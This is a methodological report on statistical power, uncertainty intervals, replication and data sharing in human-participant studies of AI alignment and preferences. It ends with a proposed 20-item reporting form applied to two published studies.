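With 40 prompts, the standard error can't fall below about 1.8 points however many people the laboratory recruits, because the term r₂/I doesn't depend on the number of participants. A 5-point effect is therefore barely detectable even with unlimited participants. Doubling the number of prompts helps more than doubling the number of participants, and it is much cheaper, since the laboratory only has to generate 80 more responses. But each prompt then gets fewer choices, so the study provides less information about any one prompt.

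The invented study's design gave it only about a 60% chance of detecting a true 5-point preference. It happened to find a 6-point preference. If it had found 3 points, the laboratory might easily have concluded that people had no preference.

When a field has no earlier results, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for a standardised difference of 0.3 to 0.4. This corresponds to a win rate of about 58% to 61% in pairwise choices, so a laboratory that wants to detect a 55% win rate needs a more precise study. The correlations have to come from a pilot or earlier work, and researchers should report which they used. If the correlations are guesses, researchers should show how the answer changes if those guesses are wrong.

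Researchers should calculate power before a study. Some calculate it afterwards from the effect they observed, but *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a software study, points out that this adds nothing to the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%. That study instead reports the smallest effect its design could have detected, as does the short-story study. In the short-story study, the smallest detectable difference between two match-ups was about 18 points, so readers can conclude very little from the 2.9-point gap between GPT-5's two reasoning settings.

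### Reporting a null result

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is small or that the study was imprecise. The interval shows which.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed a core sequence of three laboratory tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

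The interval excludes increases of more than 2.62 times and reductions of more than about three-quarters. It doesn't exclude a doubling, which many people would consider important, so "AI made no difference" would be a bad summary.

The trial is more informative in percentage points. By a rough calculation, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from about −10 to +7. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a difference of 22 points and a ratio of 2.15. The data clearly exclude a difference that large but not a ratio that large, because success was so much rarer than expected. The difference estimates how many more novices would have succeeded with these models, while the ratio estimates by how much AI multiplies the chance of success. The abstract's conclusion that AI did not substantially increase completion is fair for the difference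 but too strong for the ratio.

Hong and colleagues report most of what a reader needs to work this out, including the counts, the interval and the assumptions behind the sample size. They state plainly that the trial was underpowered, and calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. This calculation is more useful than the kind criticised above because it uses a chosen effect rather than the observed one.

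Hong and colleagues also looked for evidence in more common outcomes. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Using a model that pooled the tasks, which they label as post hoc, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Researchers who expect few complete successes should therefore plan to measure partial progress as well.

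To claim that two systems are practically equivalent, a laboratory has to show that the whole confidence interval lies within the bounds set by its smallest effect of interest. The interval is usually 90%, because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5%. If the invented study had found exactly 50%, the interval would have been 46.3% to 53.7%, which lies inside 45% to 55%, so the laboratory could have called the models equivalent for its purposes. With 52%, the interval would have reached 55.7%, and the result would have been inconclusive.

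### Several outcomes and several kinds of people

A paper should report every outcome with its interval, including outcomes that show no clear difference. The short-story study did this for six questions in each of three match-ups. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 50%, all in favour of the reasoning model, on emotion, empathy and engagement. None of the three intervals for overall preference excluded 50%. If the paper had reported only emotion and empathy, reasoning models would have looked clearly better. The paper states that its intervals are not corrected for multiple outcomes. If no real differences existed, about one of the 18 would exclude 50% by chance, so the five are probably not all due to chance, but the one that starts at 50.1% could easily be.

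Comparing p-values between subgroups can mislead, because a relationship can be significant in one subgroup and not in another even when it is almost equally strong in both. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with higher scores for nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. This was significant among people without AI (p = 0.020) but not among those with it (p = 0.075). However, the odds ratios were similar, at 1.95 and 1.84, and a direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.90, so the separate p-values are not evidence that AI compensates for weaker reasoning.

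A report that claims an effect differs between groups should include an interaction test, which tests that difference directly. If a study splits its participants into two equal halves, the estimate from each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance, so *Principles and Guidelines* advises about four times the sample. A non-significant interaction in a study of 153 people is therefore weak evidence that AI helps everyone equally.

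Suppose the invented study's participants had the ages in the earlier weighting example, where B won 60% of choices among people under 45 and 44% among older people. The interval for the older group runs from about 38% to 50.4%, so a careless writer might conclude that older people had no preference. It would be better to report that the groups differed by 16 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 22, assuming the prompts affected both groups in the same way.

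Participants can also fall into groups with opposite preferences that don't match any demographic label. For example, the average would be 56% if 144 participants chose B 80% of the time and the other 96 chose it 20% of the time. The intraclass correlation for participants would then be about 0.35 instead of 0.10, which is another reason to report it. In the short-story study, the seven readers individually chose the reasoning model between 36.7% and 80% of the time, averaging 55.2%. That is a range of 43 percentage points, whereas chance alone would typically produce a range of about 17 among seven readers with the same preference and 60 votes each.

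A chart of each participant's win rate shows disagreement between participants, but exaggerates it when each person makes few choices. With ten choices each, people with identical preferences would still have win rates that varied by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A mixed-effects model accounts for this chance variation when estimating how much participants differ.

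### Whether to require p below 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for novel claims about the effects of AI. Its reasons are that the field is young, researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and early false positives could shape both later research and deployment decisions. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends reporting exact p-values and describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" rather than as significant or not significant.

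In the invented study, B's advantage has a p-value of about 0.007 once the laboratory allows for repeated participants and prompts, so it would pass the usual threshold but fail the stricter one. That seems about right, because a single study of 40 prompts needs further checking before anyone relies on it.

There are several good arguments against the rule. Keeping 80% power takes about 70% more data. In the invented study, adding participants would not be enough, because with 40 prompts the smallest detectable effect could never fall below 6.5 points. Missed effects also matter in safety research. If a chatbot makes some users more dependent on it, a threshold under which a p-value of 0.01 is insufficient could delay a response to real harm.

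A strict threshold also exaggerates the effects that pass it. With the invented study's precision, only a result at least 6.3 points from an even split would be significant at 0.005. If B's true advantage were 5 points, every study of this design that found a significant advantage for B would overstate its size.

Dragicevic objects to any fixed threshold. In a 2024 update, he accepts p-values as long as researchers don't use them to sort results into significant and non-significant. He also concedes that people tend to read confidence intervals in the same all-or-nothing way, and that many readers want a yes-or-no answer. His objection partly applies to the recommendation in *Principles and Guidelines*, which tells researchers to treat p-values as continuous evidence but then sets a threshold.

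A stricter threshold also does not correct a wrong standard error. If the laboratory treats its 2,400 choices as independent, the p-value is a few in a billion, which is below any proposed threshold. For alignment studies, getting the interval right is more urgent than changing the threshold. It is reasonable to require a p-value below 0.005 before calling a new finding strong, but not before publishing it.

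### The dispute over error bars

Some machine learning researchers think conferences shouldn't ask for error bars. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, argues that classical statistics (significance tests, error bars and similar tools) has guided machine learning poorly. In his view, the field advanced because researchers shared data and code and competed on common benchmarks. He considers pages of robustness checks unnecessary because a reader who doubts a paper can run the code. He also thinks that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and that mandatory tests quickly stifle progress. The only requirement he supports is openness about code, data and models, which he says conferences avoid because companies object.

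Recht was replying to Jessica Hullman, who studies how people reason with data. Hullman (2025) had wondered in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* why some researchers dismiss efforts to make uncertainty reporting more thorough. In the comments below her post, she argues that the real problem is overgeneralisation, where papers test a method in a few settings and imply that it should replace whatever came before. She doesn't think significance tests are the answer, and she worries that statistics can make weak work look rigorous. But if critics reject error bars without offering another way to match claims to evidence, researchers will keep treating uncertainty as an afterthought.

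In the same comments, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the NeurIPS checklist absurdly detailed and criticised its focus on significance and error bars. One instruction he found silly is that authors should preferably report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than a 96% confidence interval if they haven't verified that their errors are normally distributed. But he thought the checklist's flaws weren't evidence against using statistics, and that future work on language models would benefit from it.

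Recht's argument is strongest for the research he has in mind, such as a paper that reports a new training method and releases code that anyone can quickly try on new data. To repeat an experiment with 240 people, another laboratory would have to recruit and pay new participants. Until one does, the interval is the only indication of how far the new participants' answers might differ. Experiments with human participants also tend to be small, so sampling error is rarely negligible.

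He is right that an interval leaves out systematic error. The range from 51.6% to 60.4% doesn't account for a laboratory choosing prompts that suit B, or for people simply preferring longer responses. A paper can calculate its error bars correctly and still be badly wrong, and reviewers who check only that error bars are present will miss this. Publishing the individual choices, as he proposes, would help here too, because anyone could then calculate an interval that accounts for variation among participants and prompts, whatever the paper reported. But a laboratory can publish both the choices and the error bars.

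The NeurIPS rule is also less strict than the dispute suggests, since authors may answer no. For studies with human participants, a better question would be how many people and prompts the result is based on, and whether the interval accounts for variation across both.

### A results paragraph for the invented study

The laboratory could report its main result as follows:

> B won 1,344 of 2,400 comparisons, or 56.0% (95% interval 51.6% to 60.4%, p = 0.007). Ties were not an option. We adjusted the interval for repeated judgements by 240 participants (intraclass correlation 0.10) and of 40 prompts (0.05). By our preregistered rule, participants preferred B. We had set 5 points as the smallest difference of interest, and the true difference could be smaller or larger than that. B won 52% of comparisons (43% to 61%) on the only nine prompts with responses of similar length, so we cannot rule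 out that participants preferred B because its responses were longer.

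## Sharing materials and replicating results

The 95% interval around the invented study's 56% allows for chance in the selection of people and prompts. It doesn't allow for a coding error, an exclusion rule that happened to suit B, or some quirk of the laboratory's recruitment. Other researchers can check for these in three ways:

- **Reproducibility** means that the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. A student downloads the 2,400 choices, runs the laboratory's code and gets 56.0%.
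- **Robustness** means that the result survives a different but defensible analysis of the same data. If a critic puts back the 31 excluded people, as in the earlier example, B's share falls to 54.2%, with an interval from 49.9% to 58.5%. By the laboratory's own rule, it could no longer say that participants preferred B.
- **Replicability** means that new data on the same question support the same answer. A second laboratory recruits another 240 people and asks them to compare A and B.

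*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that these three tests are almost uncorrelated, so passing one does little to predict passing the others.

### The 2026 studies of social and behavioural science

In April 2026, *Nature* published three large studies, one on each kind of repetition. All of them drew on papers from 2009 to 2018.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and emailed the authors when they couldn't find it. They obtained the authors' data for only 24% of the papers. Of the 140 or so papers they could test, just over half reproduced precisely and almost three-quarters reproduced at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original figures. The share that reproduced precisely was 75% when the authors had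 supplied both data and code, 43% when they had supplied only data, and 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

Data were available for 88% of papers in journals that required data sharing, compared with 16% in journals without any sharing or checking policy. Precise reproduction was also more common (71% against 40%), though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. *Principles and Guidelines* cites this as evidence that sharing requirements improve reproducibility, which is a stronger claim than Miske and colleagues make. They call the analysis exploratory, and most of the journals with such policies were in economics and political science, where researchers' habits may differ regardless of policy. A requirement very likely makes authors share more, but it is less clear that it makes their numbers more accurate.

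In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) tested robustness by giving the data from 100 studies to 457 analysts. At least five people analysed each study as they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes were reproduced less often, with only 34% of the estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, which would be about 1.4 percentage points for a win rate near 50%.

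All the analysts agreed with the original claim in just 34 of the 100 studies that Aczel and colleagues selected. Agreement was no higher for studies with larger samples or among analysts who rated their own expertise higher. It was higher for experiments than for observational studies, probably because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. These figures may overstate how robust the literature is, since Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose original result they couldn't reproduce.

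*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data the original studies hadn't used, some newly collected and some from existing datasets. The replications were large enough that the typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but only 49% of papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and showed the same pattern (55% if each claim counts separately). In about 10% of papers, the new result was significant but showed an opposing pattern.

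The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which is roughly equivalent to a win rate falling from 64% to 56%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to report a positive result.

None of these rates is a forecast for alignment research, because the papers are older than modern chatbots and come from well-known journals in other fields. A pairwise comparison is a simple experiment with one obvious calculation, so its results should be more robust than those of the average economics study. But they could easily be less replicable, because the median human evaluation in Mei and colleagues' audit had three annotators. The safest lesson is that readers of a single alignment study should expect the true effect to be smaller than the published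 one, particularly if the study wasn't preregistered.

### Repeated human evaluations of language systems

The closest direct evidence comes from ReproHum and ReproNLP. In ReproHum, more than 20 laboratories repeat human evaluations from language-processing papers. ReproNLP is a series of shared tasks that collects such repetitions. Both projects use "reproduction" for a repetition with new raters, which is a replication in this report's terms.

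*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that outsiders could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations without serious obstacles, or about 20% with help from the authors. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) lists the main obstacles in its title. These obstacles forced the ReproHum project to rethink its whole design. The project found flaws that included faulty rating interfaces, improper exclusion of raters or data, and mistakes in the reported results.

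*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repetitions. The table covers six of them, which repeat five original experiments. A pairwise ranking is the order of two systems, so an experiment with four systems has six such rankings.

| What people judged | Evaluators | Pairwise rankings that held | What happened to the scores |
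|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | 6 of 6 | Almost identical |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 | All fell, by 0.6 to 0.9 on a five-point scale |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 | The original winner came last |
| Whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors | 2 | 1 of 3 | Error rates of 16%, 33% and 67% became 57%, 51% and 54% |
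| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | Two laboratories repeated it and disagreed about the winner |

Of the 29 rankings, 17 held, and about half would hold by chance. This is a poor result, although 15 of the 29 come from one experiment, so the total isn't a reliable estimate for the field. Conditions also favoured replication, because the original authors had agreed to take part and supplied very detailed information.

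The readability experiment shows why a replication has to specify which claim it is testing. The new raters gave every system lower scores than the original raters had, but the order of the systems stayed the same. The claim "our system beats the baseline" therefore replicated, but "our system scores 4.7 out of 5" did not.

Small panels probably caused many of the failures. When only two evaluators each judge hundreds of definitions, one unusually strict person can change the results, and adding more definitions wouldn't fix that. The rule for combining judgements also mattered. When the researchers counted a definition as wrong if either evaluator objected, all three systems in the repetition had an error rate of exactly 78%.

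*ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sentence-rewriting experiment under conditions that closely matched the original, but got significantly different results. The original paper had published its scores only as a bar chart, so the replication team had to estimate the scores by counting pixels.

ReproHum has since stopped trying to match every detail of the original. When something is unclear, the laboratories agree on a reasonable solution and both use it, reasoning that a good evaluation should produce similar results despite minor differences. That seems right, since a preference for B that disappears when the font changes is weak evidence that B is better.

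When two repetitions of an evaluation contradict each other, Belz and colleagues now run the same evaluation with language models and check which group's results the models' results match. They add that the other group may have done nothing wrong. This method is reasonable for factual errors, but it would be a bad way to settle a disagreement about values, since people whose values differ from a language model's are not mistaken.

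Few researchers repeat evaluations unless a project organises the work. In 2025, ReproNLP had a track open to repetitions of any published evaluation, but nobody entered it. Everyone in the other track was a partner in the ReproHum project.

### Replications of alignment experiments

Independent replications of alignment experiments, such as debate or preference studies, appear to be rare, but the evidence is limited. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four of them on training models from human feedback. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to make the system fail) of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

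Even that limit depends on what Navaie counted. Replications usually come after a paper is published, so a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. Counting later papers that repeat earlier ones would be more informative. One person did all the coding, but a larger study with two coders is under way.

### When a second laboratory finds 52%

Suppose a second laboratory repeats the invented study with 240 new people and 40 new prompts from the same pool of requests. B wins 52% of comparisons, with an interval from 47.6% to 56.4%. The first laboratory's interval was 51.6% to 60.4%, so the first result is significant and the second is not. That difference does not by itself show that the finding failed to replicate.

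The laboratories' estimates differ by only 4 points, with standard errors of 2.23 and 2.25 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.23² + 2.25²), or about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 10.2 points. The results are compatible with no difference between the laboratories and with quite a large one.

A non-significant second result is unsurprising. If the true win rate were 56%, a repetition of this size would miss significance about 23% of the time, and if it were 54%, more than half the time. A laboratory testing the finding therefore needs a larger study than the original, with more prompts in particular.

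Researchers have no agreed test of whether a replication succeeded. *Evaluation of replication success* lists several common ones, and they give different results for the invented replication. It fails if both results must be significant, but succeeds if they only need to be in the same direction. It also succeeds if the original estimate must lie inside the new interval, since 56% is just inside it. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 such measures to their replications and got success rates from 29% to 75%. It is better to report the difference and its interval than to label a replication a success or failure.

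The calculation changes if the second laboratory uses the same 40 prompts and stored responses. Some prompts favour B more than others, and this variation is the largest source of uncertainty in each study. With shared prompts, it affects both laboratories equally, so it cancels out of the difference. The standard error falls to about 2.0 points, and the interval for the difference becomes 0.2 to 7.8. The 4-point gap is now evidence, though not strong evidence, that the two groups of participants or the two procedures differ.

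Shared prompts have the opposite effect on the pooled result. The laboratories have the same sample size and almost the same precision, so the pooled estimate is the average of their two estimates, 54%. It is based on 80 prompts if the laboratories use separate sets, but only 40 if they share one set. The table also includes a compromise in which each laboratory uses 20 shared prompts and 20 of its own.

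| Prompts | Interval for the 4-point difference | Interval for the pooled 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 different prompts in each laboratory | −2.2 to 10.2 points | 50.9% to 57.1% |
| 20 shared, plus 20 different in each | −1.2 to 9.2 points | 50.4% to 57.6% |
| The same 40 in both | 0.2 to 7.8 points | 50.0% to 58.0% |

So a laboratory that wants to know whether its participants differ from someone else's should reuse the prompts. One that wants to know which model people prefer in general should draw new ones. (These figures assume that a prompt which favours B in one laboratory favours it by the same amount in the other. If it doesn't, less of the variation cancels.)

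Pooling the first two designs gives a significant preference for B, even though the second study alone did not. Pooling is legitimate if the laboratories were estimating the same thing and both results would have been published regardless of outcome. If the first study was published only because it was significant, its 56% and the pooled average are probably too high, and the second laboratory's 52% is the better estimate. Pooling would also be a mistake if one laboratory had recruited nurses and the other teenagers, because the pooled 54% might then describe neither group. Two laboratories are too few to estimate how much results vary between laboratories in general, so the pooled interval leaves that variation out.

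Anyone with the individual choices from both studies should pool those in one mixed-effects model instead of averaging the two percentages.

### What to share

For a preference study, the most useful file has one row per judgement. Each row needs a participant code, a prompt code, the two responses, the side on which each appeared, the choice and the time. A file of majority labels has only 40 rows. Anyone who used it could get the same misleading 70% for B as the AI judge that always picked the more popular response, and couldn't calculate the right interval.

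The laboratory should also share:

- the prompts and every stored response, including those it generated and didn't show;
- the judgements of excluded participants, marked with the reason, so that others can try different rules;
- the code for the analysis and for cleaning the raw data, with the software versions;
- a codebook that explains each column, including how the file records missing answers.

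The cleaning code is easy to forget, but Miske and colleagues' results suggest that much goes wrong between the raw data and the analysed file. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

Participant data need more care, because a combination of ordinary facts can identify someone even after names are removed. A 71-year-old Quaker pharmacist may be the only one in her town. Alignment studies often ask about religion, politics and moral views, and people tell chatbots things that they would not tell a researcher. Before publishing, a laboratory should replace platform account numbers with one random code per person, so that other researchers can still account for repeated judgements by the same participant. It should also group ages into bands, drop any detail that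 the analysis doesn't use, and check how many people share each remaining combination.

Free text is the hardest part. A program can remove email addresses from 1,500 conversations, but it may not notice that a user has described a recognisable lawsuit. Miske and colleagues describe several options for data that can't be public:

- A data centre can hold the full file and let approved researchers analyse it under supervision. For conversations, this is usually the best choice.
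- The laboratory can publish the derived data, such as the labels given to each conversation, without the text. Others can then check the statistics but not the labels.
- It can publish synthetic data, which are artificial records that give the same statistical results. These are good for testing code. They are a poor basis for a robustness check, because they may not preserve a pattern that their creator never thought to look for.

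A laboratory cannot share participants' data if the consent form promised that only the research team would see it, so the laboratory has to decide what it will share before it recruits anyone.

### Four levels of transparency

*Principles and Guidelines* proposes that the strength of a paper's causal claims should depend on how far others can verify them. It distinguishes four levels:

1. **Disclosure.** The authors state whether they followed each open-science practice, and how. The invented laboratory writes that it preregistered the study and that the data are not public.
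2. **Sharing.** The authors deposit the registration, data, code and materials somewhere accessible and link to them.
3. **Verification.** Someone independent confirms that the deposit is complete, that the code produces the published numbers, and that the registration came before data collection.
4. **Repeatability.** Independent researchers test whether the result is reproducible, robust and replicable.

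The first three levels build on one another. The fourth consists of three separate tests, and a study can pass one and fail another. A new paper can't be expected to reach the fourth level, since replication takes time and other people have to pay for it. Authors can control the first two levels and should aim for both.

Conference checklists mostly stop at the first level. Mei and colleagues note that authors fill them in without outside validation and that reviewers rarely audit the answers. Verification is only slightly more common in the social sciences. By mid-2025, 19% of the 62 journals in Miske and colleagues' sample checked reproducibility before publication.

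Language models could greatly reduce the work of verifying results. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave a model the paper and data for each of 180 studies and had it write and run its own analysis. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies, reaching the original conclusion in 80% of these and coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24%. On 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model matched the original conclusion more often than they did (95% against 83%).

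The model had read the paper and may have followed it, so a closer match to the original isn't necessarily a better check. The model's estimates barely correlated with the human analysts' (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues recommend it for screening rather than as a substitute for expert judgement. A conference could already run it on every submission with shared data and send the mismatches to a person.

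### Retired models and shared prompts

Companies often retire models within a year or two, and after that nobody can generate new responses from them. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that reproducing results from a closed model, whose developer doesn't release the underlying files, depends on logs, prompts and metadata.

If the invented laboratory has published its 80 stored responses, a second laboratory can repeat the human part of the study exactly by showing the same texts to new people, even long after A and B are no longer available. But it can't test whether B would have won with a new set of responses.

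A study of live conversations is hard to repeat. Other researchers can reanalyze the saved transcripts, but new participants would say different things, and a model that has been retired can't answer them. A laboratory can reduce this problem by including an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, as one of the conditions.

The remaining option is to use a successor model. Tyner and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a hypothetical 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication in the US today could use Obama again or the current president, depending on which feature of the stimulus matters to the claim. Similarly, a replication could use any model that admits uncertainty to test the claim that people trust chatbots that do so. But if the claim is that people prefer model B to model A, testing B's successor is a new study, even if the successor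 has a similar name.

Laboratories that study different models can make their results easier to compare by including a common set of prompts with fixed, stored responses. Suppose ten laboratories show their participants the same 20 pairs of these responses. If one laboratory's participants choose very differently from the others, readers know that its participants or procedure are unusual before they look at its main result.

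The common set has to be fairly large to be useful. If each of 240 participants in two laboratories judged only two of the shared pairs, the interval for the difference between the laboratories would extend about 6.5 points either way. With five pairs each, it would extend about 4.6 points, but half of each participant's ten comparisons would then go to the reference set. The set would also need to be replaced occasionally because developers may train on public prompts, which wouldn't alter the stored responses but would make the prompts useless for testing new models. If every laboratory relied on the same 20 prompts for its main result, the field's conclusions would depend on the peculiarities of those prompts.

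## Completing the report and judging it

The facts readers need about a study are often scattered across the paper, its appendices and an online archive. A short form can bring them together, so that authors notice what is missing and reviewers don't have to search for the rest.

### A form with 20 items

The form below combines standards from several fields, and no organisation has adopted or tested it. For each item, authors should enter the fact itself or its exact location, because a bare "yes" is hard to check. "Not recorded" is an acceptable answer and much more useful than a blank.

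The last column refers to five kinds of study: values surveys, preference collection for training a model, output evaluations, oversight experiments (in which people supervise AI with some help), and studies of how AI affects its users.

| Group | What to report | Field it comes from | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 1. What "alignment" or "value" means in the study, and whose values count | Psychology | All |
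| Construct | 2. The exact question or scale, with evidence against rival explanations for the scores | Psychology | All |
| Construct | 3. How far people agree with each other, and with themselves on a repeat | Psychology | Studies where several people judge the same items |
| Plan | 4. A link to the registered plan, and every departure from it | Medicine | Studies that test a hypothesis |
| Plan | 5. The main outcome and every other outcome | Medicine | Studies that test a hypothesis |
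| Plan | 6. The reason for the number of participants and prompts | Medicine, psychology | All |
| Participants | 7. Target population, source, dates and eligibility rules | Survey research | All |
| Participants | 8. Country, language, and the traits and experience most relevant to the questions | Psychology | All |
| Participants | 9. Numbers at each stage, exclusions (including suspected AI answers), and the result with everyone included | Medicine | All |
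| Participants | 10. Consent, pay, ethics review and any debriefing | Research ethics | All; debriefing mainly for effects on users |
| Procedure and system | 11. Full instructions, training and screenshots | Machine learning, human-computer interaction | All |
| Procedure and system | 12. Assignment, order on the screen, and who knew which condition was which | Medicine | Studies that compare systems or conditions |
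| Procedure and system | 13. Model version, access route, settings, prompts and dates | Behavioural science | All except values surveys that use no model |
| Procedure and system | 14. How many outputs the researchers generated, and how they chose which to show | Machine learning | Preference collection, output evaluations, some oversight experiments |
| Procedure and system | 15. Outside use of AI, and model updates during the study | Trials of AI access | Oversight experiments, effects on users |
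| Procedure and system | 16. Any AI judge, and how often it agrees with people | Machine learning | Studies that use one |
| Results | 17. The estimate, with counts, ties, and an interval that allows for both people and prompts | Psychology, medicine | Studies that draw a general conclusion |
| Results | 18. The main claim in one sentence, with its limits | Trials of AI access | Studies that draw a general conclusion |
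| Sharing | 19. Individual judgements, prompts, outputs and code, or the reason for withholding them | Open science | All; transcripts for live conversations |
| Sharing | 20. Funding, ties to AI companies, and any privileged access | Medicine, behavioural science | All |

The idea of privileged access in item 20 comes from Navaie, who wants authors to disclose any access to models, data or computing power that an independent team couldn't get.

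### Two published studies on the form

The first example is the human study by Huang and colleagues, in which 47 Americans filled in a values questionnaire and then worked through everyday dilemmas. It provides much of the evidence for one of the paper's main claims, that people and language models often don't act on the values they state.

The second is much smaller. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, present ConVA, a method that changes a language model's internal calculations to make its answers favour a chosen value, such as security or tradition. An AI judge did most of the evaluation. Three people then labelled a sample of outputs from ConVA and two rival methods, mainly to check the judge. Gaps in the description of these labellers matter less than they would in a paper about what people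 value.

Reviewers should read the appendices first, because authors often put the human study there. Almost everything about the ConVA labellers is in Appendix G. In the values study, Appendix A explains the sample size. Appendix C contains only prompts for language models, though it looks as if it might hold the participants' instructions.

A gap in the table means that a reader can't tell, not that the researchers did anything wrong.

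| Item | Values study | ConVA labelling study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct | Ten values from a well-known theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People "enact" a value by choosing an action written to express it. | An output is aligned if it favours the intended value, from the same ten. |
| 2. Measure | A standard 40-item questionnaire and one example dilemma. Two experts matched actions to values with 91% accuracy. No check on whether people chose actions for other reasons. | One sentence for each criterion. Full wording only for the AI judge. |
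| 3. Agreement | Same option on 69% of repeats. | Kappa of 0.90 for alignment and 0.93 for fluency. No repeats. |
| 4. Registered plan | No mention of one. | No mention of one. |
| 5. Outcomes | Several correlations, with no main one. | Alignment and fluency, with results for both. |
| 6. Numbers | A calculation for 107 dilemmas and 43 people. | No reason for three labellers or 100 questions. |
| 7. Source | Prolific; adults born and living in the US. No dates. | "The university", though the authors come from several institutions. No dates. |
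| 8. Traits | Age, race, gender, education and employment, but not chatbot use. | High-school-level English. |
| 9. Exclusions | 55 enrolled and 47 analysed. No count of earlier dropouts, result for all 55, or test for AI answers. | No mention of any. |
| 10. Ethics | Name of the ethics board and project number. $20 for about two hours, or $5 for failing the attention checks. Nothing on consent. | Standard campus pay, with no amount. Nothing on consent or review. |
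| 11. Instructions | Missing. | Missing, apart from an assurance that the labellers understood the task. |
| 12. Order and blinding | Questionnaire first. Unclear whether the order of options varied, except on repeats. | Unclear whether labellers knew which method produced an output. |
| 13. System | Names of the ten models, access routes and temperature. No dated versions. | Llama-2-7b-chat and the method's settings. No dated version of the AI judge. |
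| 14. Outputs | All 20 actions that two models wrote for each dilemma, split into five questions. | Ten questions per value, at random from 100. |
| 15. Outside AI use | Not applicable. | Not applicable. |
| 16. AI judge | None for the human data. | GPT-4o, which agreed with the labellers' majority on 94% of outputs for alignment and 98% for fluency. |
| 17. Estimate | A correlation of 0.41, without an interval. | A rate for each labeller and method, without intervals. |
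| 18. Claim and limits | A claim about "humans". The discussion mentions the restriction to US residents. | A claim that ConVA is effective. No limits for the labelling study. |
| 19. Sharing | Public code and results. Unclear whether these include participants' answers. | Public code and data. Unclear whether these include the labellers' votes. |
| 20. Interests | No statement. | Names of the funders. One author works at Huawei. |

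The most serious gap in the values study is that it doesn't report the instructions given to participants. Huang and colleagues told the language models to choose the most "appropriate" action or response, or the "best" one. If participants read similar wording, they were recommending an action, but if they were asked what they would do themselves, they were predicting their own behaviour, which is closer to acting on a value.

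The example dilemma suggests another explanation for people's choices. A parent learns that their three-year-old son will spend a day at the home of the other parent's new partner. The parent could, for example, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed about new partners, or insist on a say in all such plans. Many people would choose the meeting simply because it's better advice. This could also explain why the average choices of people and models correlate at 0.99, even if they don't share values.

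The correlation of 0.41 between stated and enacted values is very uncertain because it rests on only ten values. A rough calculation that treats the values as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.83, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a very strong one. The correlation also appears to compare group averages. If so, it can't show whether a person who prizes security tends to choose secure options.

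Readers can easily criticise the sample size calculation because the authors published it. They aimed to estimate to within 15 percentage points how often each person chooses a value when it is on offer. That is a wide margin when random choice among four options would give 25%. Each person's profile is therefore noisy, which probably accounts for some of the striking variation between people. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, so their profiles are much less noisy.

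Readers can check some of the numbers against each other. If 47 people received $20, eight received $5 and Prolific added a one-third fee, the total would be $1,306.67. The paper gives $1,303.40, which is close enough to confirm the counts.

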